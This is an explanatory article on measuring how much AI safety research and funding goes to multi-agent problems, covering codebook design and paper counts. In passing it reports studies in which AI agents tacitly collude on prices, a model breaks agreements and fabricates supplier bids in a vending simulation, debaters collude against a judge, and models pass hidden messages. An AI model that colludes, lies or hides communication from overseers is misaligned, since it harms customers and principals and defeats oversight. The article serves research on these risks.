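# Measuring the share of AI safety papers and funding devoted to multi-agent problems, 2020 to 2026

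## What the share measures and why people want it

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Single-agent alignment is the part concerned with making one system, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a far more capable future machine, act as its developer or user intends. Multi-agent safety deals with harm that arises from the interaction of several AI systems, which can happen even when each of them works properly. Since about 2020, some researchers have argued that the field spends too little effort on multi-agent safety. The share measures that effort as a fraction of all AI safety work.

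### An example with two companies

An agent, in this literature, is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders, with some independence. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose two biscuit makers each tell an agent to buy the flour their factory needs as cheaply as possible, and both agents do exactly that. Both companies are content, and the agents passed every test that either company ran beforehand.

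Things can still go wrong in at least two ways. First, each agent may learn that raising its bid only leads the other to do the same, so both keep their bids low, and the mills end up as badly off as if the two companies had formed a buyers' cartel. This can happen without anyone at either company asking for it and without the agents exchanging a message. Second, after a poor harvest, each agent may buy early to protect its own factory, the other may react to the shrinking stock by buying even earlier, and both companies may end up with warehouses full of overpriced flour. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the first failure collusion, meaning cooperation where people wanted competition, and the second conflict. They use "conflict" broadly, for any case where agents with partly different goals reach one outcome when another available outcome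 would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.

Their third category, miscoordination, covers agents that share a goal but still fail to achieve it. To demonstrate it, they trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Each rule was good on its own, but the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations when they shared a road. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

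More single-agent alignment would not have helped the biscuit makers, since their agents were already aligned. More generally, Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Neither company can fix the problem alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may have agreed on rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. As shared governance decreases, the company that deployed an agent is less able to apply the available controls.

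The closest experiments for judging whether the flour market is realistic involve sellers, and they support the worry with some large qualifications. In the simulated markets of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents built on large language models kept prices up without any agreement. Three competing agents could push prices higher than two, though they took longer to settle. With four, prices dropped and the collusion became less stable. Pairing a language-model agent with an older kind of learning algorithm stopped sustained coordination.

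High prices are also weaker evidence of collusion than they look. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel holds only if its members punish cheating. They tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing the rival's response with its behaviour in the original. Two groups of agents, each trained against a different kind of rival, earned the same cartel-level profits when paired with copies of themselves. Only one group ever punished a price cut, and only in four of nine training runs. Customers pay too much whether or not the agents enforce high prices, but a regulator would need a different remedy in each case.

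Agents with different principals have already traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with no human sign-off on any deal. In the main run, the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In side runs, Anthropic randomly assigned people a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger one did. As far as anyone could tell, their agents served them loyally, and they did worse because they faced stronger agents. This happened even though Anthropic had not set up the market to be adversarial.

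A paper about one simulation can sometimes reasonably be classified as either multi-agent or single-agent work. Vending Times reported on a simulation in which the company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a year, free to email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, while another, Claude Opus 5, broke eleven agreements and finished with the most money. The collusion and the conflict that followed are multi-agent problems. But Claude Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), and an owner who never wanted lies told in the company's name would call that a clear failure of single-agent alignment.

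### The two agendas of 2020

The biscuit example has several agents and several principals, but either can occur without the other. One company may put twenty agents on a job, or several companies may share a single agent, which then has to decide whose order goes first. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts 29 directions of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI by the number of humans who delegate a task and the number of AI systems that receive it, with the number of humans listed first. An institution counts as one human if it is united enough to act like one.

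| Critch and Krueger's term | In the flour market | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One company, one agent | Does the agent buy what the company wants? |
| Single/multi | One company with separate agents for buying, storage and transport | Do the agents work together? |
| Multi/single | Two companies sharing one agent | Whose needs come first? |
| Multi/multi | Two companies, each with its own agent | What happens when the agents meet? |

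Critch and Krueger judged that the technical work people cited as relevant to catastrophic risk had so far dealt mainly with the single/single case, in which one person directs one AI system. They thought this focus could mislead because that situation would not last. According to their multiplicity thesis, once somebody has a powerful system that obeys one person, outsiders will want a say in it, its creators may disagree over how to use it, they can profit by selling copies, and competitors will build their own.

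Critch and Krueger set out both sides of whether researchers need to prepare for that world in advance. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, under which governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and argue that people who have good single/single tools will work out the rest through ordinary politics. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted and the American stock market briefly collapsed. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which side would prove right, but argued that it is wise to study the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world needs the answers. They also declined to rank their 29 directions, so readers can't determine the right share from ARCHES.

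The other agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), came out in December of the same year. It proposed a new field, cooperative AI, to study how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. It described alignment as work on "vertical" problems, where a machine has one clear principal, whereas cooperative AI would work on "horizontal" problems, where several principals all have preferences that matter. Taking those preferences as given, the paper listed four capabilities the parties need to cooperate: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions. In one of its traffic examples, a driver may gladly let another car cut across the lane, but only if that car can commit to not stopping there.

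The two agendas partly overlap. Critch and Krueger were concerned with extinction and included the case of one owner with many machines. Dafoe and colleagues were concerned with cooperation at every scale, from parking spaces to pandemics, and counted tools for cooperation between humans as part of the field. They also warned that without a precise scope, "cooperative AI" could become a collection of loosely related ideas, which is also a problem for anyone trying to count the field.

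Dafoe and colleagues also made an early attempt at counting. They wanted to know whether AI research paid enough attention to situations in which cooperation is possible, as opposed to games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They used keywords to sort papers on multi-agent problems into common-interest, mixed-motive and conflicting-interest work, then checked which kind each discipline cited. Conflicting-interest work made up a clearly larger fraction of multi-agent citations in machine learning papers than in economics papers. They acknowledged that the keyword sorting was a rough proxy, and the result covers multi-agent research in general, with no separate figure for safety. Still, the study has the parts that any such measurement needs: a sorting rule, a total to divide by, and a unit, here citations.

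### One fraction, three units

Written out, the share is

share = multi-agent safety work ÷ all AI safety work

with both quantities in the same unit and over the same period. Everything above the line must also appear below it. This sounds too obvious to mention, but it is an easy mistake to make. Suppose someone finds 150 multi-agent papers among 1,000 safety papers, then decides to include 400 papers on general game theory that the original thousand did not contain. Adding them only to the top gives 55%. Adding them to both gives 39%.

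The usual units are papers, researchers and money. Researchers are best counted in full-time equivalents (FTE), so that two people who each spend half their time on a topic add up to one. Here is an invented field, with round figures chosen only to show the arithmetic:

| Unit | All AI safety | Multi-agent safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in a year | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Researchers (FTE) | 500 | 40 | 8% |
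| Money | $200 million | $6 million | 3% |

All three shares are correct. They differ because a multi-agent paper in this field costs $40,000 and the average safety paper costs $200,000, five times as much. In general,

money share = paper share × (cost per multi-agent paper ÷ cost per safety paper)

and the same holds for researchers, with working time in place of cost. Large differences of this kind are plausible in the real field. A university group can study bargaining or price-setting with small models; Tran and Yu, who work at the University of Massachusetts, trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. A company that tests alignment methods on its largest models spends far more on computing and salaries, and may publish only some of what it learns. A count of papers would then flatter multi-agent safety and a count of money would do the reverse.

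The units also differ in timing. A grant enters the money count when the funder awards it, but the papers it supports enter the paper count perhaps a year or two later. If funding for a topic has just jumped, the money share will rise before the paper share does, even though both are correct.

### Who uses the number

Funders have the most direct use for the share, because they decide where the next grant goes. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a call of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google's charitable arm. One reason Google DeepMind gave was that most safety evaluations test models in isolation. On its *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* page, the Cooperative AI Foundation says that market forces will take care of some multi-agent problems and that the fund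 is for those they miss. Hammond and colleagues had earlier called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They thought this was because multi-agent systems were still rare and even the single-agent problem remained unsolved.

These claims are all about quantity, but none includes a percentage. With one, a funder could check whether the gap is as wide as people believe, and check again in two years to see whether the money had changed anything. The share of funding is the natural measure for this, ideally with company spending listed separately, because the argument about market gaps depends on what companies already do.

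A research manager with three posts to fill faces a similar choice, but with staff instead of money, and would rather know how many people already work on each problem. So would a doctoral student looking for a topic. Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for researchers in that position, who already cared about the risk and wanted somewhere to begin. The paper share also helps a student somewhat, by showing how crowded the topic is and how much there will be to read. It doesn't measure how much the problem matters or whether more work would lead to progress, and all of these people need a view on both before they redirect money or their careers.

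### The order of the steps

The measurement starts with a written rule for what counts as multi-agent safety, which can be narrow, middling or broad. The rule has to come before the counting, or the person counting will be tempted to adjust it to fit the result. The next step is to define the total body of AI safety work to divide by, which is just as open to dispute. The count then covers papers at the large conferences, papers from AI companies, and finally research agendas and the people who work on them. Different readers will classify some of the same papers differently, and searches will miss others, so each count needs an estimate of its error. The funding share is grants for multi-agent safety divided by total safety funding. The last step is to judge whether the resulting ratio amounts to neglect, meaning less effort than the problem's importance and tractability would justify.

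## Deciding which work counts as multi-agent safety

Two careful people can read the same thousand abstracts and calculate different shares of multi-agent safety work because one counts research on voting rules and the other does not. A codebook, a written set of sorting rules, shows where they disagree, though it can't settle who is right. The codebook below lets a coder apply three definitions in one pass, so a reader who dislikes one can use another without repeating the count.

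The narrow definition covers only work whose stated aim is to reduce harm from interaction between several AI systems. The middle definition adds work on AI that serves several principals, mostly pluralistic alignment, or research on aligning AI with many people who disagree. The broad definition adds general research on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It also includes game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and mechanism design, which uses that mathematics to write rules for markets and votes. It covers structural risk too, which is harm from the incentives and institutions around AI rather than from one faulty system or malicious user.

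### Five questions for an abstract

The coder, who may be a person or a language model, reads the title and abstract and takes these questions in order:

1. Does the work deal with two or more AI systems whose actions affect one another, even if the experiment uses only one? If not, go to question 4.
2. Does the abstract give understanding, measuring or reducing a harm as an aim? If not, go to question 4.
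3. Would that harm vanish, or change in kind, if there were only one AI system? If so, the paper is narrow. Record whether the systems serve different principals, and stop.
4. Does the work concern AI that has to balance or combine the wishes of several principals? If so, the paper is middle. Stop.
5. Is the subject of the work cooperative MARL, game theory, mechanism design or structural risk? If so, the paper is broad. If not, it is outside all three definitions.

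Any paper that meets the narrow definition also meets the middle and broad ones. Many papers that meet only the broad definition have no safety aim, so researchers using that definition to calculate a share must add them to the total as well as to the multi-agent count.

The test in question 3 comes from Hammond and colleagues, who excluded any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. They excluded alignment itself for that reason. Without such a test, almost any paper about a faulty model could count as multi-agent safety, since most models will eventually interact with another one.

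Some papers are easy to classify. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of how to govern collusion between language models in simulated markets, fits the narrow definition of multi-agent safety because it deals with several models and a stated harm that requires more than one seller. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), a position paper on the harmful group behaviour that can emerge among agents, also fits.

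Deciding which kinds of cooperation are harmful is harder, and the market study lists it among the open problems in preventing collusion. The two biscuit makers' agents would save fuel by sharing a lorry, but they would cheat the mills by agreeing on a ceiling price. The coder doesn't have to solve this problem and only needs to check that the researchers present the behaviour as a harm they want to understand or prevent.

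The table lists eight disputed kinds of work, the usual code for each, and the change that would make a paper of that kind count as narrow.

| Kind of work | Usual code | Narrow if |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative MARL benchmark | Broad | The aim is to measure harm between agents |
| Pure game theory | Broad | It models a harmful encounter between AI systems |
| Mechanism design | Broad | The rules aim to prevent collusion or conflict between agents |
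| Preference aggregation | Middle | It also tackles conflict between AI systems |
| AI debate | Outside | It studies collusion between the debaters |
| Prompt injection | Outside | It studies the spread from agent to agent |
| One company's team of agents | Outside | The stated concern is harm from their interaction |
| Structural risk | Broad | The harm passes directly between AI systems |

### Games, markets and votes

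Melting Pot is a collection of test games for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) agents. The agents train with one set of partners and then meet unfamiliar ones, often in situations where selfish play hurts everybody. Hammond and colleagues cite it when they discuss agents that have different principals and must work together without having trained together. That is a good reason to count it as multi-agent safety work, because an agent that fails such a test may also fail with unfamiliar partners in the real world.

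A benchmark paper that names no harm still counts only under the broad definition, because turning a better score into a safer deployment takes much more work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an expert meeting in Singapore that May, says MARL research has shown that designers can make agents cooperate more reliably, but that nobody has yet transferred these techniques to frontier AI systems. More reliable cooperation would also be useful to a warehouse operator with no interest in AI safety.

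Pure game theory is even further from multi-agent safety. A theorem about repeated games may explain why two pricing agents collude, but economists were proving such theorems decades before pricing agents existed, and a count that included them all would be mostly economics. GT-HarmBench, a benchmark described on EuroSafeAI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety* page, tests whether 15 frontier language models cooperate or defect in 2,009 high-stakes scenarios drawn from a public catalogue of AI risks. It counts as narrow multi-agent safety work because of its stated aim, even though the mathematics is old.

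*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* starts from the premise that cooperation failures among aligned agents could be catastrophic, but argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave. It proposes studying the properties of agents instead, including some that researchers can observe in a single agent. Question 1 is about what the work deals with, not how many agents the experiment contains, because a coder who looked only at the set-up would exclude a clearly narrow paper like this one.

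Mechanism design papers can use the same mathematics for different purposes. One paper may design an auction to raise more money from advertisers, while another may design a flour auction in which neither agent gains by panic-buying after a bad harvest. Only the second fits the narrow definition of multi-agent safety. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends work of this second kind, including markets adapted to AI participants and systems of reputation, mediation and contracts for agents.

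Preference aggregation means combining many people's wishes into one decision, for instance by a vote on how a chatbot should answer questions about religion. It may involve only one AI system, in which case nothing can go wrong between systems, but it involves several principals, and Critch and Krueger gave that situation its own place in their grid. Readers who think the field neglects people with conflicting interests will want to count this work, while those worried about price-fixing will not, because a fair voting rule for one chatbot doesn't stop two chatbots from colluding. Both positions are reasonable, and the middle definition is meant to let the count serve both.

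### Debate, infection and teams with one owner

In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, who may be a human. This is meant to let the judge supervise systems more capable than itself. Hammond and colleagues describe proposals like this as implicitly multi-agent. They also list collusion as a danger for safety schemes that set AIs against one another; debate fails if the debaters cooperate to fool the judge.

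Most debate research, however, has another purpose. It tries to keep a capable system from misleading its supervisor, a problem that would exist even if there were only one such system in the world, and it uses a second debater as part of the remedy. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a philanthropic funder's research agenda, makes the same distinction, listing debate under oversight of superhuman systems and multi-agent risks under a separate heading.

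The same reasoning applies to some work with "multi-agent" in its title. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Jaques argued that safety training should treat users as agents who adapt to the model's defences. She described using multi-agent reinforcement learning to make a language model harder to misuse. This may well be a good idea, but the codebook leaves it out because the harms it addresses, such as a model explaining how to build a bomb, need only one model and one person. A coder can tag such papers "multi-agent method" so that anyone who disagrees can add them back.

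Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attack works on a lone agent, but an infected agent can also pass the instructions on to others, and then the damage depends on which agents communicate with each other. Hammond and colleagues include such infectious attacks among their case studies. A practical rule is to count papers on how the attack spreads between agents and leave papers on how it enters an agent to ordinary security research.

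Even experts find this distinction hard to apply consistently. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus has a principle on multi-agent stability, which it defines by failures that come from interactions between agents rather than from any individual agent or outside compromise. But its examples include worms that spread from agent to agent, and those normally start with an outside compromise.

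Whether to count teams of agents with one owner matters more, because they are so common. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the text of the joint funding call, says that they make up most current multi-agent deployments. One argument for leaving them out is that the owner suffers when the team fails and can fix it. Another is that their failures differ in kind from those of other multi-agent systems. A second paper with the main title *Institutional AI* (2026), on governing large populations of agents, argues that miscoordination can be addressed with technical remedies such as shared protocols and better error handling. Collusion and conflict come from what the agents stand to gain, so safety training may not remove them. Hammond and colleagues add that better general capabilities should reduce miscoordination but could make conflict and collusion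 worse.

An owner has less incentive to prevent harm that falls on someone else. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, counts cases in which one company's agents acted together against outsiders. The codebook's narrow definition therefore includes papers on teams of agents with a single owner whenever the stated concern is harm from the agents' interaction. The codebook also records whether the agents serve different principals, so readers can set these papers aside. Papers that aim only to make a team write better software do not meet the definition.

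### Structural risk

Suppose two AI companies each shorten their safety tests because they fear the other will launch first. Their AI systems never interact, but as in the flour market, each side acts sensibly given what the other is doing, and both end up worse off. The remedies also overlap, since the companies need promises they can check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a class of such harms, which arise in societies of humans and AI systems through competition, struggles over resources and the reactions of institutions.

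Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "structural risk" differently. It defines structural risks as harms from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The flour market fits that definition exactly, and so do most failures in Critch and Krueger's multi/multi case, so the definition makes most of narrow multi-agent safety a part of structural risk. In the codebook, structural risk is the outermost addition, because the term there covers only harm that runs through people and institutions. Using one scheme's labels in the other would therefore reverse the nesting.

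The main objection to counting structural risk is that the category is so large. Google DeepMind calls it much bigger than the other categories, says each risk in it often needs its own approach, and leaves it out of its paper's scope for such reasons. Work in labour economics, arms control and competition law could all qualify. Structural risk is also hard to place under a single heading. The 2026 Singapore Consensus discusses gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over economic, cultural and governmental roles, under both loss of control and institutions for AI agents. A broad count should therefore report structural risk separately, because it may otherwise obscure the other categories.

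### Where published taxonomies draw the line

Published taxonomies differ on how to classify these cases, although using one would save a lot of work. One researcher's 2025 taxonomy of technical AI safety has a heading for multi-agent alignment, with mechanism design, cooperative AI and pluralistic alignment as its example topics. That heading's scope falls between the middle and broad definitions, and anyone who counts with it would have to reread the papers to separate out those that fit the narrow definition.

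Hammond and colleagues stay much closer to the narrow definition. Besides their three kinds of failure, they name seven conditions that make failure more likely. Agents may hold private information, or be unable to make promises that others trust. Errors may spread from one agent to the next (classed under network effects), and agents that adapt to one another may set off feedback loops (classed under destabilising dynamics). Training and competition may favour badly behaved agents. A group may acquire goals or abilities that no member has, and attackers may find weaknesses that a lone agent would not have.

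Pluralistic alignment appears only in their discussion of what multi-agent risks imply for ethics.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has no heading for multi-agent work and covers it mainly in one paragraph under robustness testing, with the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but not among other self-driving cars. The 2026 Singapore Consensus kept that paragraph and added two sections, one on trustworthy multi-agent interaction and one on infrastructure and institutions for agents. It also added the stability principle in the companion report.

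| Topic | 2025 taxonomy | Hammond and colleagues | 2025 Singapore Consensus | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between AI agents | Multi-agent alignment | Miscoordination and conflict | Robustness testing | Multi-agent interaction |
| Aligning AI with people who disagree | Multi-agent alignment | Ethics | Specification | Specification |
| AI debate | Scalable oversight | Safety, as an implicitly multi-agent method | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight |

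Using each year's Singapore headings as categories would make multi-agent safety seem to appear from nothing in 2026. Interest probably did grow, but the new heading would have produced that jump even if researchers had written the same papers. A count from 2020 to 2026 needs one codebook for all seven years, and if the rules change partway through, someone has to recode the earlier papers.

Shared vocabulary can also mislead. Hammond and colleagues count price-fixing in a market as collusion, while *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses the word for agents that coordinate to get around safety constraints. Two agents that fix flour prices without breaking any safety rule would be colluding under the first meaning but perhaps not under the second.

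### Stated aim or likely use

The codebook classifies work by its stated aim, meaning what the researchers say it is for, rather than by its likely use, meaning what the coder thinks it will help with. Likely use is an attractive criterion because a general result on how agents make believable promises may do more for safety than a weak paper whose abstract opens with a warning of catastrophe. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites general work on multi-agent systems and MARL as progress against miscoordination, conflict and collusion, whether or not the researchers were thinking about safety.

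Stated aims are also easy to fake. The same document warns, in its discussion of oversight, about "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. Safety funding gives researchers a reason to do this. With a $10 million call open for multi-agent safety, a group that builds agent teams could add a sentence about cascading failures to its next abstract without changing its research, and the narrow share would rise.

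A worse problem with classifying papers by likely use is that almost any safety research could help with multi-agent problems. Google DeepMind's technical paper sets structural risks aside but notes that much of the work it discusses will be relevant to them anyway. That is surely correct, since an agent that lies to its owner is also more dangerous in a market full of other agents, and research on honesty helps with both problems. If relevance were enough, most single-agent alignment work would count as multi-agent safety, and the share would approach 100%. To avoid that, coders would have to guess years in advance how much each paper will help, and those who believe the field neglects multi-agent problems may guess differently from those who don't.

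Funders' labels can't replace either method. The Foresight Institute, which funds research on emerging technologies, has a programme area on safe multi-agent systems, covering collusion, negotiation and tools to help groups form shared preferences. Its examples of past projects include a test of whether agents can collude through hidden messages, which is plainly narrow. They also include a web application for workshops on AI scenarios and a study of embedded agency, in which an agent's own machinery is part of the world it acts on. The embedded-agency project has a safety aim, but its description names no harm from interaction between AI systems. The Foresight Institute may have seen a connection, but a coder who has only the description can't check it.

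A paper's stated aim is a better basis for the main count than its likely use, because two people who disagree can discuss the same sentence. The coder should copy out the sentence that justifies each answer to the question about harm. If there is time, a second coder can judge likely use for a random subset of papers, which would show roughly how much the results of the two methods differ.

### One label or several

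Under single-label coding, each paper goes into exactly one category. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of conference papers, takes roughly this approach, using a language model to read each title and abstract and assign safety papers to a subdomain. The advantage is that the topic shares add up to 100%. Under multi-label coding, a paper can belong to several categories, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

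Single-label coding tends to undercount multi-agent safety because papers on it often also address another subject. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other" risks than a risk of their own. A paper on agents that coordinate a cyberattack could be coded as cybersecurity or multi-agent safety, and a coder who must choose one will often pick the older, more familiar category.

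Categories overlap even within multi-agent safety. Almost all of the 13 case studies by Hammond and colleagues carry at least two labels. For example, hidden messages between language models count as both collusion and a security problem. The flash crash of 2010 falls under network effects and destabilising dynamics but under none of the three failure modes, so a coder who looked only for miscoordination, conflict and collusion would miss one of the best-known examples in the literature.

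Suppose that among 100 safety papers, 6 are only about multi-agent safety and 9 more divide their attention equally between it and another topic. Single-label coding gives 6% if coders always assign the divided papers to the other topic. Multi-label coding gives 15%, and counting each divided paper as half gives 10.5%. The 15% figure is the right measure of how much of the field touches multi-agent problems. The 10.5% figure is fairer for comparing topics in a chart whose shares must add up to 100%. To allow all three calculations, coders can answer the five questions for every paper, whatever else it is about, and record one main topic and any others that get equal attention.

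### Why a search for "multi-agent" fails

Counting search results for "multi-agent" would be much quicker, but it has become a poor way to identify safety work because the phrase is now used mostly in software engineering. Since the rise of large language models, developers have built teams of them in which one model plans, another writes code and a third checks it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System*, already described the area as a research hotspot whose output reviewers were struggling to keep up with. They sorted its applications into solving complex tasks, simulating scenarios and evaluating agents.

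Two searches for papers on language-model multi-agent systems returned eight from 2025 and 2026. When short passages from each were coded with the five questions, none of the papers met the narrow or middle definition. The sample is small, so this gives only a rough idea of the result.

Five papers fall outside all three definitions. *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses automated search to find good designs for agent teams, and *MALBO* (2025) uses statistical optimisation to do the same. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects design patterns for practical applications. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) surveys ways for models to work together, and *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) compares the standards agents use to exchange messages.

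Two more surveys, *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025) and *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025), meet the broad definition because they cover MARL. The last paper, *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026), is a doubtful case. It criticizes builders of these systems for often putting technical efficiency ahead of fairness, trust and other social considerations. This concerns people's welfare, but not clearly harm that one AI system causes by interacting with another.

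Eight papers are far too few to estimate a percentage, and the search terms favoured engineering. Even in a random sample of eight, finding no narrow papers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. The sample does show the kind of paper that a keyword count would wrongly include.

The meaning of "multi-agent" has also shifted. The 1999 survey *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* treated selfish behaviour by agents as one of the main difficulties in designing a multi-agent system. In the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the multi-agent problem was that someone might copy an AI and let the copies act in parallel. By 2025, *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* defined such a system as agents coordinating toward a shared goal, which leaves out the conflict of interest that makes the flour market dangerous.

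Adding the word "safety" to the search is of only limited help because it brings in research on keeping robots from bumping into each other, and work like Jaques's on making a single model safe. It also misses narrow papers that use only terms such as "algorithmic collusion" or "bargaining failure". Searching for "debate" also brings in unrelated work, since engineers use the word for models that criticise one another's answers to improve them.

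A method that stops being a safety topic and becomes standard practice can inflate a count of safety papers. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that a keyword-based tally of papers on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to this shift.

Keywords are still useful for gathering candidates. The keyword list should be long and include terms from neighbouring fields, such as "collusion", "negotiation", "social dilemma", "mechanism design" and "social choice". A coder then has to read every abstract the search returns.

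## Choosing the body of AI safety papers to divide by

The choice of total can add or remove tens of thousands of papers, whereas disputes over the codebook affect tens or perhaps hundreds. The total depends on whether AI safety includes work such as explaining a medical image classifier, removing racial bias from credit scores, or getting a car to recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. Very little of that work involves several AI systems interacting, so including it lowers the multi-agent share by increasing the total while barely changing the number of multi-agent papers.

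Existing collections of AI safety papers from the 2020s range from 1,780 papers to about 56,000. Their compilers defined safety differently, searched different sources and covered different years.

### The Research Almanac

The largest collection is the Research Almanac, an online dashboard from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. The definition, which ETO calls broad by design, includes robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, monitoring, testing and research on training the people who use AI.

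The collection's size can be estimated from the Almanac's country table. ETO lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author for 2019 to 2024 and puts them at 21% of the total, which implies about 56,300 articles. The 21% could be rounded from anything between 20.5% and 21.5%, so the total could be between 55,000 and 57,700. China's 6,772 articles, at 12%, give almost the same total, and Germany's 2,588, at 5%, imply a total of no more than about 57,500. The collection therefore has about 56,000 articles, give or take a couple of thousand.

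According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to build and test the automatic classifier that selected the 56,000 articles. In the test, 73.1% of the articles it flagged were about AI safety, and it found 79.8% of the AI safety articles. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles don't belong there and about 10,000 others are missing. The definition also seems hard for people to apply, because when a second person labelled 256 of the hand-labelled articles, the two agreed on only 75%.

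The Almanac doesn't treat multi-agent work as a branch of AI safety. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts multi-agent systems and self-driving technology on a page about autonomy, which covers roughly 23,000 articles for the same six years. The closest item in the safety definition is research on AI systems that coordinate with humans or "other non-AI agents". That would include research on a delivery robot that gives way to a cyclist, but not on one that gives way to another robot.

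That list of topics is not exhaustive, and a paper on the colluding flour buyers would probably still be included. ETO assumes that nobody intends an AI system to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn, so a buyers' cartel would count as a harmful side effect. But the definition ordinarily excludes research agendas, including both agendas of 2020. It also excludes indirect effects on society, and therefore most work on structural risk.

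A bigger obstacle is that ETO can't release the underlying corpus, because commercial providers license part of the data. An outsider can use 56,000 as the denominator but can't apply the codebook to the articles themselves. The Almanac also covers only public research in English.

The corpus also changes between versions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, 30% of them with American authors. That is about 13,500 articles, more than the newer table shows for a later period with a larger total. The lower count in the newer table is probably due to ETO's improved data on authors' affiliations, rather than a fall in American output. Trend figures should therefore all come from the same version.

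### Safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences

Conference proceedings are much smaller, and anyone can check them. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model judge whether each was actually about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

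Judging by their keywords, 3,483 of the 6,442 papers have some safety content. Of these, 2,874 are purely about safety and 609 mix safety with ethics. The other 2,959 are purely about ethics, so dividing by all 6,442 gives a share little more than half as large as dividing by 3,483. Roytburg and Miller were studying whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together (mostly they don't), so they didn't need topic categories. They left out preprints, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. The yearly total falls from 1,871 in 2024 to 1,275 in 2025 only because the official records did not yet include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences.

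Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reviewed nine of the same venues plus one more, including those missing proceedings, and found far fewer safety papers (2,182 out of 69,290). They included only main-track papers, which explains some of the gap. They also defined safety more narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and put robustness and explainability for ordinary models in a separate class.

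They studied how AI safety treats harm to Black people, but they also sorted the safety papers into 19 topics. One topic, multi-agent safety, has 19 papers, or 0.9%. This count is probably low because each paper has only one main topic.

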